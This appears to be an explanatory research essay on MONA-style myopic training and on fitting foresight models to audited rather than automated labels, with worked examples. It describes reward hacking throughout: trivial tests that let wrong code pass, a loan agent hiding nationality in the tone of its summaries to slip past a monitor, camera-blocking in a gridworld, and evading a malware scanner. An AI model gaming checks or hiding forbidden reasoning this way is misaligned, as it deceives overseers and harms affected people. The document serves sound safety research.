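# Training foresight models on audited outcomes instead of the reward an agent can game

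## What a foresight model learns from its labels

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error from numerical scores. At any moment the agent is in some state, such as having a half-finished piece of software and its instructions. It takes an action, such as writing a file or running a command, which brings it into a new state. The score for an action is its reward, and training adjusts the agent to take highly rewarded actions more often. Developers train language models this way on mathematics and programming because an automatic check can supply the reward with little compute, by comparing an answer with a known solution or running code against tests.

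In many such tasks the reward comes only at the end. An agent that makes forty edits and then passes the tests receives a single 1, which doesn't show which edits helped. Developers usually address this with a value function, which estimates the total reward still to come from a given state. Lambert's textbook on training language models, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, compares it with the outcome reward model, which estimates at each token (a word or piece of a word) the probability that the whole answer will prove correct. Developers fit an outcome reward model to a fixed collection of answers labeled as successes or failures, and a value function to the current agent's own attempts. But when the only reward is a 1 for success at the end, the expected reward still to come equals the probability of success, so the two predict the same kind of quantity.

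A foresight model takes a state and an action as input and predicts how well the rest of the task will go if the agent takes that action now. It is also called a value model or critic in the literature.

### Rewarding one step at a time

*MONA*, a blog post by Farquhar, Lindner and Shah about a training method of that name, describes two ways an agent can come to take the future into account, foresight via optimisation and foresight via reward. Ordinary reinforcement learning produces foresight via optimisation. The training procedure credits each action with all the rewards that later follow from it, so the agent learns any long plan that ends in a high score, including plans that nobody foresaw or would want. With foresight via reward, an overseer judges how useful an action looks for the future and includes that judgement in the reward for that action.

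The method's full name is Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, the Google DeepMind paper that introduced it, switch off foresight via optimisation altogether. Their agent chooses its action in state $s$ by the rule

$$\pi(s)=\arg\max_{a}\left[\,r^{I}(s,a)+r^{A}(s,a)\,\right]$$

Here $r^{I}$ is the immediate reward for action $a$, and $r^{A}$ is the approval, the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. Ordinary reinforcement learning uses the expected sum of all later rewards in place of $r^{A}$. Under the MONA rule, later rewards don't affect the present choice, and the paper proves, under its causal model of the two training schemes, that the agent therefore has no incentive to bring about particular future states or rewards. It still has an incentive to influence the approval it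 gets now.

The case for this design depends on two assumptions. First, an overseer can judge a single action more easily than a long sequence, because a sequence gives the agent room to tamper with later evaluations or reach situations no human has experienced. Second, a reward hack (a high score for behaviour the designer did not want) does less damage when it takes one step than when it takes several. MONA targets multi-step hacks, in which an early setup action earns nothing by itself but makes a later hack possible or easier. It does nothing against single-step hacks.

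Every step of every training run needs an approval, and people are slow to provide them. A foresight model is an obvious substitute because it can be fit once to finished runs and then used to score each action. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the approval for an action equals the expected future reward under the best possible policy, the one-step agent performs as well as the best long-horizon agent. "Best" here means best according to the reward as written. If that reward counts hacks as successes, approvals that predict it perfectly will lead a one-step agent to the same plans that one-step training was supposed to rule out.

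### The gap between two kinds of label

What a foresight model ends up predicting depends on how developers fit it. For success and failure labels, Lambert gives the standard loss, binary cross-entropy. Suppose a certain state and action occur many times in the training data, and a share $m$ of those runs carries the label 1. If the model predicts $p$, its average loss on these runs is

$$-\left[\,m\log p+(1-m)\log(1-p)\,\right]$$

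and this is smallest at $p=m$. With enough data and a flexible enough model, the prediction is therefore the share of runs that received a 1. Real models also generalise between similar states and only approximate that share, but it is what the fitting aims at, whatever the labels happen to mean.

Now let $R=1$ if the automated check accepts the result of a run, and let $C=1$ if the agent in fact did the intended task in a permitted way. A model fitted to automated labels estimates $P(R=1\mid s,a)$. One fitted to true outcomes estimates $P(C=1\mid s,a)$. Accepted runs are either truly successful or hacks, so

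$$P(R=1\mid s,a)=P(R=1,C=1\mid s,a)+P(R=1,C=0\mid s,a)$$

Truly successful runs are in turn either accepted or wrongly rejected, so

$$P(C=1\mid s,a)=P(R=1,C=1\mid s,a)+P(R=0,C=1\mid s,a)$$

Subtracting the second line from the first removes the shared term and leaves

$$P(R=1\mid s,a)-P(C=1\mid s,a)=P(R=1,C=0\mid s,a)-P(R=0,C=1\mid s,a)$$

The error from using automated labels equals the probability of a hack minus the probability that the check rejects good work. The first term, called leakage, is the part of an action's predicted value that comes from hacks counted as successes.

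*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026), a mathematical study of training on automated checks, assumes that the check never rejects a correct response. The last term then vanishes, and the probability of acceptance is the probability of a correct response plus the probability of a hack. This assumption can fail in practice, for instance when a test accepts only one wording of an error message. The two errors can also cancel out. If an action leads to hacks in 10% of runs and to correct responses being rejected in another 10%, the predicted value is exactly right, but the leakage is still 0.10.

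### Thorough tests and trivial tests

In one environment from Farquhar and colleagues' paper, an agent reads a programming problem, writes tests for it, and then writes a program that has to pass those tests. The reward for the test-writing step depends on whether each test is valid and correct, but not on whether the tests together cover the problem. One of the problems asks whether a triangle with three given sides is isosceles. If the agent writes ten correct tests that all use triangles with two equal sides, a program that answers "True" to every input passes all ten.

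A hypothetical agent in this position can start by writing either thorough tests or trivial ones. Correct programs always pass both kinds. When it writes thorough tests, 60% of its programs are correct, and no wrong program passes. When it writes trivial tests, 20% of its programs are correct, and another 75% are wrong but still pass.

| First action | Correct and passes | Wrong but passes | Fails | Value from automated labels | Value from audited labels |
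|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough tests | 60% | 0% | 40% | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Trivial tests | 20% | 75% | 5% | 0.95 | 0.20 |

A foresight model fitted to automated labels scores trivial tests at 0.95 and the alternative at 0.60. When the model is fitted to audited labels, which come from a careful review of each program, the score for trivial tests falls to 0.20, while the alternative stays at 0.60. The entire 0.75 difference between the two scores for trivial tests is leakage.

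Leakage changes the agent's choice only when the worse action has more of it and the gap is larger than the better action's real advantage. If both actions had leakage of 0.20, both values would be too high by the same amount and thorough tests would still rank higher. Thorough tests have a real advantage of 0.40, so the ranking flips once trivial tests lead to wrong but passing programs in more than 40% of runs. Setup actions are dangerous because they concentrate the leakage on themselves, which widens the gap.

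Judged by pass rate alone, training would appear to improve the agent. An agent that picks each first action half the time passes in 77.5% of runs and writes a correct program in 40%. Once training has moved it entirely to trivial tests, it passes in 95% of runs but writes a correct program in only 20%, so about 79% of its passing programs (75 of every 95) are hacks. More automated labels would not expose this drop in correctness. Moya and colleagues prove that, without further information about correctness, the record of prompts, responses and verdicts looks the same whether or not some of the accepted responses are wrong. A 95% pass rate is therefore as consistent with 20% of programs being correct as with 95%.

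The audited values are specific to this agent, which tends to write lazy code when lazy code will pass. A more diligent agent might write correct programs after trivial tests too, so the figure of 0.20 goes out of date as training changes the agent. The audited values also score a hack no lower than an honest failure. If trivial tests had led to 65% correct programs and 30% hacks, they would have had the higher audited value, at 0.65 against 0.60. An overseer who minds hacks more than failures needs a different formula. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026), for example, subtracts a predicted probability of hacked behaviour from a predicted probability of intended behaviour.

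### Why a one-step agent still takes the bait

Suppose both sets of tests are valid and correct and earn the same immediate reward. Under the MONA rule, the agent then chooses the tests with the higher approval. If the approvals come from the automated-label model, the agent writes trivial tests, because they immediately receive 0.95 and thorough tests receive 0.60. The agent doesn't need to plan for the second step because the approval already includes a forecast of it, but the forecast is of the automated label instead of the audited outcome. Shortening the agent's horizon removes its own reason to prepare a hack, but doesn't protect against an approval that rewards the preparation.

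Farquhar and colleagues see this danger and say that approval should not depend on the observed consequences of the agent's action. In the blog post, they also rule out step rewards worked out backwards from outcomes. In the paper, they rank ways of constructing approval by how much each depends on outcomes. Near the safe end, the overseer predicts how useful an action will be without watching what happens. At the other end, the overseer plays out the whole task, observes the final reward and passes it back, which is ordinary reinforcement learning. In between, the overseer consults a stronger predictor, such as a prediction market. If traders notice that an action sets up a hack that will earn a high reward, they will forecast a high reward, and the overseer will approve the action without knowing why it scores so well.

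A foresight model fitted to automated labels is in much the same position as those traders. Its parameters reflect the results of many similar past actions, though it has no access to the outcome of the present one. Making it better at predicting the labels makes the problem worse, because a crude model that missed the link between trivial tests and passing would do less harm than one that had learned it perfectly.

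Audited labels change what the model forecasts and, if the audits are right, remove the leakage. But they do not restore everything MONA offered. MONA relies on an overseer's own judgement to approve actions, which keeps the agent to plans that make sense to the overseer, even if nobody could recognise a hack from the finished work. A model trained on audited outcomes can approve an action that nobody can explain, provided that auditors judged earlier runs with similar actions successful. This could be a gain, since the MONA paper concedes that its agents would probably miss good moves that people don't understand. However, it depends on auditors being able to tell a hack from a success once the work is finished, and MONA was designed not to need that ability.

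### Automated, realised and audited outcomes

Instead of using auditors, one could train a foresight model on realised outcomes, which are what happens in the world. Examples are whether a borrower repaid a bank loan and whether a software project's maintainers merged an agent's change (accepted it into the shared code). Realised outcomes differ from both automated verdicts and audited ones.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes*, found that critics trained only on benchmark runs with unit-test labels did no better than guessing at separating good from bad outcomes when coding agents were in real use. They measured this by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure, where 0.5 is chance. The critics' AUC was 0.48 for merged changes and 0.45 for the survival of the agent's code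 in the final merge. Similar critics with real outcomes in their training data reached 0.64 and 0.65. Part of the difference may come from the tasks, since benchmark runs have a single instruction and real users keep talking to the agent, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the labels.

A merge doesn't prove that the agent's work was good either. Wang and colleagues point out that users may revert the agent's changes or push their own fixes before merging, and that several conversations may contribute to one merge. A good change can also stay unmerged because no reviewer is free. The identity above applies here if $R$ stands for "merged". The error is then the probability that the work is bad and merged minus the probability that it is good and unmerged.

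Loans show a different weakness. Whether a borrower repaid is very clear, but repayment doesn't establish that the agent made the decision properly. If a lender forbids decisions based on nationality and the agent grants a loan on that basis, the run is a failure under the definition of $C$ used here, even if the loan is repaid in full. To label the run correctly, an auditor has to check how the agent reached the decision as well as whether the loan was repaid.

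An audited outcome is a verdict from careful human review, or from a much stronger check, on whether the agent did the intended task in a permitted way. These verdicts are expensive, so developers will usually audit only a fraction of outcomes (the audit rate) and use that sample to correct the automated labels on the rest. In Moya and colleagues' analysis, an audit always reveals the true label. Real auditors recognise only some of the hacks they examine, a share called their sensitivity, and every hack they miss enters the foresight model's training data as a success.

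## Loan decisions: when the outcome looks correct but the method is forbidden

A careful reviewer could see that the programs behind the trivial tests were wrong. In Loan Application, another environment from Farquhar and colleagues, the result doesn't show the fault. An agent decides whether to grant a $5,000 loan and is supposed to ignore the applicant's nationality. More of its decisions match the record if it breaks that rule.

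The agent in each run is Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model. It first reads an application and writes a summary of the relevant factors, which should leave out nationality. It then sees only its summary and answers "accept" or "reject". A copy of the same model that stays fixed during training acts as a monitor, rating each summary from 0 to 10 for how much it mentions or hints at nationality. Each point lowers the agent's reward by 0.1. The agent also gets +1 if its decision matches the record and −1 if it doesn't.

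The researchers built the record to make nationality tempting. They generated applicants at random and marked each one "accept" if income exceeded expenses and "reject" otherwise. Next they reversed a random 30% of these labels. Only then did they assign nationalities, making every "accept" Welsh and every "reject" English. The correct decision therefore agrees with the sign of the applicant's cash flow (income minus expenses) 70% of the time and with nationality 100% of the time. The best average reward without nationality is

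$$0.7\times 1+0.3\times(-1)=0.4$$

while an agent that knows the nationality can earn 1. An average well above 0.4 is a sign that nationality has reached the decision.

Farquhar and colleagues trained agents with ordinary reinforcement learning and with MONA, using identical rewards. The only difference was whether the reward for the decision also counted towards the summary that came before it. The MONA agents finished with scores close to 0.4 and the ordinary agents scored almost perfectly, yet the monitor's penalties stayed below 0.002 out of a possible 1 for both.

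The ordinary agents had learned to signal an applicant's nationality through the tone of the summary. In one example, the applicant is a teacher who earns $61,468 a year and spends $61,113. Neither version of the summary mentions her nationality, but when she is Welsh, the agent describes teaching as a stable profession and presents her finances favourably. When she is English and everything else is the same, the agent warns about her small disposable income and suggests checking her employment history.

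The monitor did little to cause this behavior. In one experiment the researchers accidentally reversed its sign, so that it rewarded mentions of nationality, and the agent still hid the information in its tone. They think the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before this training, which led it to convey nationality indirectly.

### Changing only the nationality

To check whether nationality was causing the decisions, the researchers changed it in each application and kept everything else the same, including the correct answer. An agent that ignores nationality should get the same reward, while one that relies only on nationality should fall from +1 to −1, because every nationality now indicates the wrong answer. The ordinary agents' reward dropped sharply, and the MONA agents' reward hardly changed. Both results held across five training runs per method.

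The researchers also tested how much the hack depended on the two steps working together. They gave the agents' summaries to a frozen Gemini 1.5 Flash and compared its decisions with the agents' own. Early in training, the frozen model earned nearly as much from the ordinary agents' summaries as those agents did, so the slanted wording could sway a model that had taken no part in the training. The gap later widened, which the researchers take as evidence that the agents had become better at decoding their own summaries.

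### Roll-out approval

Rolling out an action means letting a model continue the task from that point to see how it ends. Farquhar and colleagues tried using rollouts as a source of approval. The agent wrote a summary, a frozen model made the loan decision from it, and the score for that decision became the approval for the summary. Training still optimised the agent one step at a time. This looks like a reasonable precaution because the frozen model never learns, so the agent can't develop a private code with itself at a later step.

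The paper compared roll-out approval with approval from a language-model rater, which judged the summary without seeing any decision. Changing the nationality made little difference to the agent's reward under the rater but a larger difference under roll-out approval, so the forbidden behaviour had returned. The paper plots this result but doesn't give the size of the difference in its text.

Invented figures show how this can happen. Suppose a neutral summary lets the frozen model follow cash flow perfectly. The model's decisions then match the record 70% of the time, and the summary earns an approval of 0.4. If the agent instead slants its summaries by nationality and the frozen model follows the slant in 90% of cases, the approval rises to 0.8. The agent receives this approval as soon as it writes the summary. The approval carries the later reward back to the first step, as it does when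 an automated-label model gives the approvals, but here the frozen model actually completes the hack.

However, the two approvals differ in more than their use of outcomes. The rater looked for signs of nationality, whereas the roll-out measured agreement with a biased record. A rater asked to predict that agreement might also have favoured slanted summaries. The experiment shows that approval based on outcomes can bring the hack back, but not what would have happened if the verdict on each outcome had counted the use of nationality as a failure.

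### What an audit would have to examine

Farquhar and colleagues did not train any agent on audited outcomes, so the lesson for auditing here is inferred from their set-up. If an auditor checked each decision against the record, an agent that encodes and decodes nationality perfectly would pass every time, while an honest agent that follows cash flow would pass 70% of the time. A foresight model fitted to these verdicts would prefer slanted summaries, as it would with automated labels. Auditing every run would not help unless the audit also judged how the agent reached its decisions.

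An auditor is unlikely to detect the use of nationality just by reading the agent's summary. The monitor read every summary and found almost nothing, and each version of the teacher's summary is defensible until the two are compared. The auditor could instead adapt the researchers' test and run the agent again on the same application with the other nationality. Because the agent samples its text, its answer might change by chance, so the auditor would need to run each version several times. If the acceptance rate changes with nationality, the auditor would label the outcome a failure.

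The table gives the values a foresight model would learn if the agent used the available information perfectly and the auditor made no mistakes.

| Source of the label | Neutral summary | Slanted summary |
|---|---|---|
| Automated match with the record | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Audit of the decision against the record | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Audit that also varies the nationality | 0.70 | 0.00 |

This kind of audit requires several runs per outcome, and the auditor must know in advance which attribute to vary. That is easy here because nationality is a single word in an otherwise random application. In a real loan file, a name or a place of birth could still indicate nationality after the auditor changed that word.

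### Six ways of constructing approval

Roll-out approval belongs to the ranking that Farquhar and colleagues give of ways to construct approval. The full list has six entries, in roughly decreasing order of safety:

1. **Predicted outcomes with the overseer's policy.** The overseer imagines finishing the task personally and approves an action if it would help. This is among the safest options and the most restrictive, since the agent gains nothing from a plan that the overseer couldn't carry out.
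2. **Overseer prediction of action value.** The overseer predicts how useful the action will be if the agent continues, without watching what it does next. People can often judge a plan that they couldn't have devised, so the agent has more freedom. The authors expect this to be the right choice in many cases, and they use it in their main experiments.
3. **Delegation to a more powerful predictor.** The overseer relies on a research team or a prediction market. The agent's plans must then make sense to the predictor, but the overseer has to worry about whether the predictor shares the overseer's aims.
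4. **Simulated outcomes with the overseer's policy.** The overseer finishes the task in a simulator or the real environment and bases the approval on the resulting reward. This excludes hacks that the overseer is very unlikely to complete. It doesn't exclude hacks that the agent can nudge the overseer into completing unknowingly, and the authors cite their roll-out experiment as an example.
5. **Simulated outcomes with the agent's policy.** The agent finishes the task in a simulator. If the simulator is perfect, the incentives are similar to those of ordinary reinforcement learning. An imperfect one at least gives the agent no reason to exploit features of the world that it leaves out.
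6. **Recreating reinforcement learning.** The overseer passes back the real final reward, and nothing remains of MONA's protection.

The paper leaves it to others to map this range in a realistic setting. Heath began mapping it in a gridworld, but did not test either kind of simulated outcome or return to the loan task.

Training on audited outcomes isn't on the list, but it could reasonably be placed between delegation and recreating reinforcement learning, depending on how often developers refit the foresight model. The model resembles the delegated predictor in the third entry, but it learned to forecast from what happened in real runs, which is the information ordinary reinforcement learning uses. If developers fit the model once and freeze it, the current agent's outcomes never affect the model's approvals. If they keep refitting it to the agent's latest runs, those outcomes affect the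 approvals after a delay, and the method becomes more like ordinary reinforcement learning with an audited reward.

The list also leaves out which outcomes count as successes, which is what an audit changes. It ranks approvals by how much they depend on outcomes, so two roll-outs could rank the same even if one is scored against the biased record and the other by an auditor who varies the nationality. Only the first scoring method would reward a slanted summary.

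### The case for keeping outcomes out

Farquhar and colleagues' rule against basing approval on observed consequences would exclude audited outcomes too, however careful the audit.

One reason is that people may be unable to judge an outcome even after seeing it. The paper's example is move 37 in the second game of the 2016 match between AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, and Lee Sedol. The move looked like a blunder to leading players, who later recognised it as brilliant. They could trust the result because the rules of Go define winning exactly. When the reward is imperfect, a baffling plan with a high score may be brilliant, or it may exploit a mistake in the reward. The authors don't assume that humans can tell which.

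They also argue that training against a check can teach an agent to evade it. Suppose an agent tasked with making money starts sending ransomware, and a scanner catches the outgoing code. If developers penalize the agent for setting off the scanner in ordinary reinforcement learning, it may learn to compress the code so that the scanner misses it. They compare this to using a weak antibiotic, which selects for resistant bacteria. The same problem can arise with audits that supply training labels.

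Farquhar and colleagues became stricter about predictions over time. Their blog post lists prediction markets among the acceptable sources of approval. The paper still allows them, despite its warning about traders who forecast the reward from a hack. About three months later, the team ruled out approval based on any highly accurate simulator, including a prediction market. Someone who watches an accurate simulation and rates the ending is in effect rating the outcome, so the agent again benefits from setting up endings that people like for the wrong reasons. The team wants the future to influence approval only through paths that a trusted human can imagine and approve of.

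They do allow for very short-term consequences. In a comment on the blog post, a co-author recommends showing the overseer the immediate result of each action by a computer-using agent, because this seems safe and would prevent many simple errors.

### The case for letting verified outcomes in

One objection in the same comments is that if judges never learn what an action led to, training may produce actions that impress the judges but accomplish nothing. The reply was that an overseer who approves a wrong click will see the history at the next step and approve going back, so a modest agent would be inefficient but still useful.

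Experimental evidence indicates that judgements made before the outcome is known can be badly wrong. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained shopping chatbots on feedback from simulated customers. A customer might need a television with 8K resolution, and only the chatbot could see which products had it. Some chatbots learned from ratings given straight after the conversation, and others from ratings given after the customer had seen a simulated outcome, such as whether the television met the need.

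The researchers then tested two of these chatbots on 200 people. Right after the conversation, satisfaction was almost the same: 3.74 out of 5 for the chatbot trained on immediate ratings and 3.69 for the one trained with hindsight. Once participants learned whether their purchase met the requirement, the first chatbot's rating fell to 2.65, while the second's was 3.71. True utility, measured from −1 for an unsuitable purchase to 1 for the cheapest suitable one, averaged −0.16 for the first chatbot and 0.43 for the second. Their regret rates were 0.64 and 0.23.

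Farquhar and colleagues respond that misleading a customer in this way is a single-step hack and so outside MONA's scope. They would rather improve the overseer's judgement of each step than use hindsight, which they think invites multi-step hacks. But the two experiments also differ in that the customer can see the chatbot lied once the television arrives, whereas nothing looks wrong when a loan decision matches the record. The loan agent could not alter the record, just as the chatbot could not alter the television. The hack succeeded because the forbidden method helped the agent match the record, so a truthful report of the outcome would have misled an evaluator who cared about fairness.

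Unaided predictions can also be poor in research. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025), 43 expert researchers carried out randomly assigned research ideas, some written by experts and some by a language model. Reviewers' scores fell significantly more after execution for the model's ideas than for the experts'. According to figures collected in *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), the model's ideas scored 6.00 on expected effectiveness before execution, against 4.83 for the experts' ideas. After execution they scored 4.13 against 4.78, though this difference was not statistically significant. An agent trained on the reviewers' initial scores would have learned to write the kind of ideas whose scores later fell more.

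Training on known results can also improve prediction. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) describes a system built by fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on 6,000 pairs of research ideas with known results. With a tool for retrieving papers, the system picked the more successful idea in 64.4% of natural language processing pairs, beating human experts by a large margin. It reached 63.6% accuracy on unpublished ideas. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) reports that smaller models trained on public leaderboard results matched or beat frontier models at a similar task.

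Both papers propose using such predictors as reward models for systems that generate ideas, which would effectively make the predictors foresight models. The papers support audits only indirectly, because their labels are published results that may not have been checked for hacks. According to the 2026 paper, its leaderboard data may also be noisy. A predictor that is right 64% of the time is wrong on about one pair in three, and an agent trained against it could learn to seek out those errors.

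### What each side gives up

Developers who train without outcomes give up strategies like Move 37, whose value no overseer can foresee, and lose a way to correct an overseer who is consistently wrong. The paper proves that a MONA agent can match or exceed an expert's expected reward, so the agent needn't be limited to imitation. But the proof assumes that each approval equals the reward the expert could expect to earn after that action. An overseer who forecasts as poorly as the reviewers of those research ideas would not meet that condition.

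With audited outcomes, developers give up MONA's protection against multi-step hacks that auditors cannot see.

How much this matters depends on the task and on how capable the agent is. In 2025, Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems then in use and advised developers to improve their monitoring first. They intended it for stronger systems, and for special cases where developers cannot tolerate even rare hidden failures and do not trust their monitor to find them all. Whether the loan task is one of those special cases depends on the audit. An auditor who can change the applicant's nationality and rerun the agent has a good chance of catching the hack, but one who sees only the summary and the decision would probably approve the decision.

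## A gridworld with a blocked camera: labels for intended and hacked behaviour

The loan experiment does not show what happens when approval is based on verdicts that count the forbidden method as a failure. Camera Dropbox, the third environment in Farquhar and colleagues' paper, comes closer to showing this because it is small enough for a computer to calculate the true value of every move.

Camera Dropbox is a gridworld in which an agent moves one square at a time on a four-by-four board. The board has a hole in the bottom left corner and two boxes that the agent can push. A camera just outside the bottom right corner points along the bottom row towards the hole. The agent should push one box into the hole, and the episode (one attempt at the task) ends when the camera detects a box going in. But a box left on the bottom row blocks the camera's view. The agent can then push the other box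 in undetected, for instance from above, and push the blocking box in afterwards.

The agent trains on an observed reward of +1 for every box that goes in and −0.01 for every move, with a limit of 50 moves. The researchers also defined an ideal reward, which the agent never receives. It gives +1 for the first box and −1 for any further box, with the same penalty for moves. If the intended route takes 10 moves, it earns 0.90 under both rewards. A hack that puts in two boxes in 20 moves earns 1.80 under the observed reward and −0.20 under the ideal one. The observed reward corresponds to an automated label, and the ideal reward to a flawless audit of every run.

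### Approval from a well-behaved policy

Farquhar and colleagues used value iteration to compute the best policy for the ideal reward. This method works backwards from the end of an episode to find the best total reward still obtainable from each position. They used these totals as the approval. A foresight model would make the same predictions if it had perfect audits, unlimited data and a well-behaved agent to learn from. The immediate reward was still faulty and gave +1 for a second box.

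An agent that looked one step ahead did not learn to block the camera. The hack became more common as the researchers lengthened the agent's optimisation horizon, the number of future steps whose rewards count towards the present choice. Blocking the camera takes a few moves and earns nothing until the second box goes in, so the agent benefits only if its horizon is long enough to include that second reward. In a variant where blocking the camera took one, two or three boxes, the agent could have a longer horizon without hacking when more boxes were needed.

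Agents with long horizons still hacked even though the approval contained no leakage, because they received the faulty reward directly. Training the foresight model on audited labels therefore helps only if the rest of the training doesn't expose the agent to the same fault over many steps.

The researchers also added random errors to the approval, drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero. As the errors grew, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well. This is probably because moving one step closer to finishing leads to a position worth only 0.02 more than moving one step further away, so an error of 0.1 can easily make the worse move look better. A longer horizon lets the agent count the reward for the box itself. Even with large errors, at least one horizon gave strong performance without hacking.

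Very noisy approval could be worse than none at preventing hacking. When the researchers set approval to zero everywhere, the agent again needed a longer horizon to solve the task, but it avoided hacking better than when the approval errors had a standard deviation of 0.9.

These results don't show that the method tolerates hacks leaking into the labels, because leakage always raises the value of blocking the camera, while a random error is as likely to lower it as to raise it.

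The researchers repeated the comparison with neural networks and proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common algorithm that improves a policy in small steps. Over ten runs of each method, ordinary PPO converged on the hack and MONA on the intended behaviour. When they started MONA from a policy that always hacked, it unlearned the hack in about as many steps as it needed to learn the task from scratch, so its success didn't depend on the policy never having discovered the hack.

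### Heath's two classifiers

All these approvals came from exact calculation, which is impossible in any realistic task. In a preprint of March 2026 that has not gone through peer review, Heath replaced the calculation with models fitted to examples. The models are two logistic classifiers, which multiply each input feature by a weight, add up the results and convert the total to a probability. Their inputs are the time step $t$, the state $s$ and the action $a$, sampled from runs in the gridworld. One predicts whether the run will show the intended behaviour and the other whether it will show the hack. The approval is the difference:

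$$r^{A}(t,s,a)=\hat{P}(\text{intended}\mid t,s,a)-\hat{P}(\text{hacked}\mid t,s,a)$$

This formula scores a hack lower than a failure, but the ideal reward does not, because the +1 and −1 for two boxes cancel. The table shows the difference with invented figures for two moves, leaving out the penalty for moves.

| Move | Intended | Hacked | Expected observed reward | Expected ideal reward | Heath's approval |
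|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push a box towards the hole | 60% | 5% | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| Leave a box in the camera's view | 10% | 70% | 1.50 | 0.10 | −0.60 |

A model fitted to the observed reward would favour blocking the camera, while a model fitted to either of the other targets would favour the honest push, by a wider margin with Heath's target.

The description of Heath's method doesn't explain who or what assigned the training labels, so it's unclear whether they amount to perfect audits. They probably came from the simulator, though this is an inference. The simulator records every position of the boxes, and the experiment needs some rule for sorting runs into intended, hacked and failed to report its results. Labels from such a rule would be equivalent to an audit that covers every run and never misses a hack. Heath's aim was to see how MONA performs when approval comes from an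 imperfect learned model, and the paper doesn't present the experiment as a test of label quality.

Heath varied the number of training samples (512 or 2,048), the horizon (1 or 4) and the training budget (768, 1,536 or 3,072 PPO steps). In some versions, Heath also calibrated the classifiers, adjusting their probabilities to match observed frequencies more closely. The best learned approval used 512 samples, a horizon of 1 and 1,536 steps.

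| Training | Hacked | Intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with exact approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with the best learned approval | 0.0% | 11.9% |

Only the last row comes from a new training run. Heath took the other two rows from result files that Farquhar and colleagues released with their code.

### Why zero hacking is weak evidence

The agent with learned approval rarely did anything useful. If the remaining episodes were failures, it failed about 88% of the time. Its average return under the true objective was −0.363, not far above the −0.50 an agent would get by wandering for all 50 moves. Blocking the camera and then scoring twice is harder than scoring once, so an agent that seldom scores once would rarely hack, regardless of what its approval rewarded.

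The training budget probably explains much of this. If a PPO step is one move on the board, as is usual, 1,536 steps are about 31 full-length episodes. The original experiments ran for about a million steps, or 20,000 such episodes. Ordinary reinforcement learning might also have shown little hacking after 31 episodes, so comparing its 91.5% with the learned approval's 0.0% means comparing an agent that had time to discover the hack with one that didn't. Heath acknowledges that longer training could lead to either competence or hacking.

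The classifiers may also have been too simple. In this game, the value of a move depends on combinations of features. For example, moving left is useful when the agent stands just to the right of a box on the bottom row, but may be useless one square higher. A logistic classifier gives each feature a fixed weight, so it can't represent such combinations unless the designer supplies them as features. Its approvals could be too vague to teach the agent either the task or the hack. Heath asks whether the absence of hacking reflects MONA's constraint or just a signal too weak to train any coherent policy.

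Most of the results also come from a single random seed, the number used to generate the random events in a run. Heath notes that the software can give different results even with the same seed. Heath's code differs from the original in its neural network and reward scaling, so the bottom row of the table isn't directly comparable with the others.

The experiment shows how far learned approval can fall short of exact approval, even when its labels were probably clean. Exact approval supplies the right value for every position, while a learned model has to infer those values from a few hundred samples. The small dataset and crude model still cause errors when the labels are clean.

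### The comparison still to run

To find out what clean labels contribute, researchers would have to change only the labels. Heath's suite includes a deliberately misspecified version of exact approval, but that changes calculated values rather than the labels a model learns from.

A direct test could record one set of runs and fit the same foresight model to it several times. One copy would predict the total observed reward and another the total ideal reward. These labels differ only on hacked runs, by two points. Other copies could train on the ideal reward but keep the observed reward for a known share of the hacked runs, as if an auditor had missed them. Each copy would then supply approval to one-step agents with identical budgets. The approval formula should be the same for every copy, because subtracting a probability of hacking, as Heath does, adds a penalty that a model without audits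 cannot learn.

Many of the recorded runs would need to contain hacks. If only 2% did, the labels would be nearly identical, and so would the models trained on them. Farquhar and colleagues' ordinary agents hack in most episodes, so mixing their runs with those of honest agents would provide enough hacks. Training should also last about a million steps, over many seeds, and include agents that start from a policy that always hacks. These agents are competent enough to hack from the beginning, which removes the main doubt about Heath's result.

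The agents that receive approval from the observed reward are the control. If they hack and the agents with clean labels don't, the labels caused the difference. If none of the agents hack, the test can't show whether labels matter, because something else in the set-up is preventing the hack. If agents with clean labels hack or fail, clean labels are not enough for that model and that amount of data.

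### Screening experience with a model fitted to clean runs

In *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026) use clean data differently. They fit a predictor of future reward to runs without hacks, then use it to decide which later experiences the agent may learn from. They tested this method, MCVL, with ten seeds per task and longer training runs than Heath's.

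In MCVL, the predictor learns from the same faulty reward as the agent, but the seed data it starts from excludes every run in which that reward goes wrong. The data contains no hacks, so there is no leakage. MCVL selects clean runs instead of auditing individual outcomes and correcting wrong labels.

The agents in these experiments store each experience as a record of the state, the action, the reward and the next state, and learn by sampling from the store. MCVL checks new records before they enter:

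1. If the reward is close to what the predictor expected, the record goes in without further checks.
2. Otherwise, MCVL makes two copies of the agent and trains both for the same number of updates, one with the new record and one without it.
3. Both copies play out trial runs, and the predictor, frozen for the comparison, scores them.
4. The record enters the store only if the copy that learned from it scores at least as well as the other. If it doesn't, MCVL discards the record and restarts the episode.

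The score for a trial run of $n$ steps is

$$\hat{G}=\sum_{t=0}^{n-1}\gamma^{t}R_{\psi}(s_t,a_t)+\gamma^{n}Q_{\theta}(s_n,a_n)$$

where $R_{\psi}$ predicts the reward for a single step, $Q_{\theta}$ is a value model for everything after step $n$, and the discount factor $\gamma$ makes later rewards count for less. The gridworld experiments used 5,000 training updates for each copy and 20 trial runs of 30 steps.

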